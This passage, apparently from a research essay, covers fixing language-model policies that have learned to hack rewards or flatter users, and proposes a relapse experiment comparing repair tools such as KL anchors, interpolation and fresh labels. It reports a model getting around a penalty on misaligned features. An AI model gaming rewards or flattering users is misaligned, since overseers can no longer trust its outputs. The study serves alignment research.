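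Such a change doesn't always last when it is built into training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model got around a penalty on misaligned features during a second pass through the data. In the paper's own experiment, which instead removed the relevant directions completely, the misalignment didn't return on a second pass.

Interpolation is the easiest of these to try, since averaging the current weights with earlier ones takes almost no computation and no new data. It removes some of the useful learning along with some of the bad habit. The trainers also have to choose how far to move back toward the earlier weights, and if they don't move far enough, the model may settle into the same behaviour again.

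### An experiment on relapse

None of these experiments compares the tools on a learner that has already settled into a misaligned steady state and then removes them. To do this, researchers could train a policy until it consistently hacks or flatters, then continue the same training to check that the behaviour persists. They would save several versions, from one that has just settled to one with almost no variety left in its behaviour.

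Researchers would start separate runs from each saved version to test a KL anchor to the original model, a pessimistic ensemble, an exploration bonus, fresh labels, audits, good examples, interpolation and a restart. A control set would have no intervention. Every run would get the same number of labels and the same amount of computing. In a task like the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, a program could measure the true reward exactly. A second task, with simulated users who prefer flattery, would cover case B.

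The researchers would then remove each tool and continue training for at least as long as the policy originally took to settle. Half the runs would go back to the original reward, and half would get a corrected one. If policies relapsed only under the original reward, the tool would have worked but the reward would still need fixing. If they also relapsed under the corrected reward, the repair would have been incomplete.

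The original model should go through the same final stage for comparison. If a repaired policy learns the bad behaviour faster than a model that never had it, the repair did not remove all of its effects, even if both models looked equally good beforehand. The tests should include agent tasks and prompts that resemble the original training, because misalignment appeared in both of those settings when ordinary questions did not reveal it.

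Each condition would need many independent runs, since a thousand answers from one model are weak evidence of how often a repair fails. If none of ten repaired policies relapsed, the true relapse rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 runs and no relapses, that upper limit would fall to about 10%.
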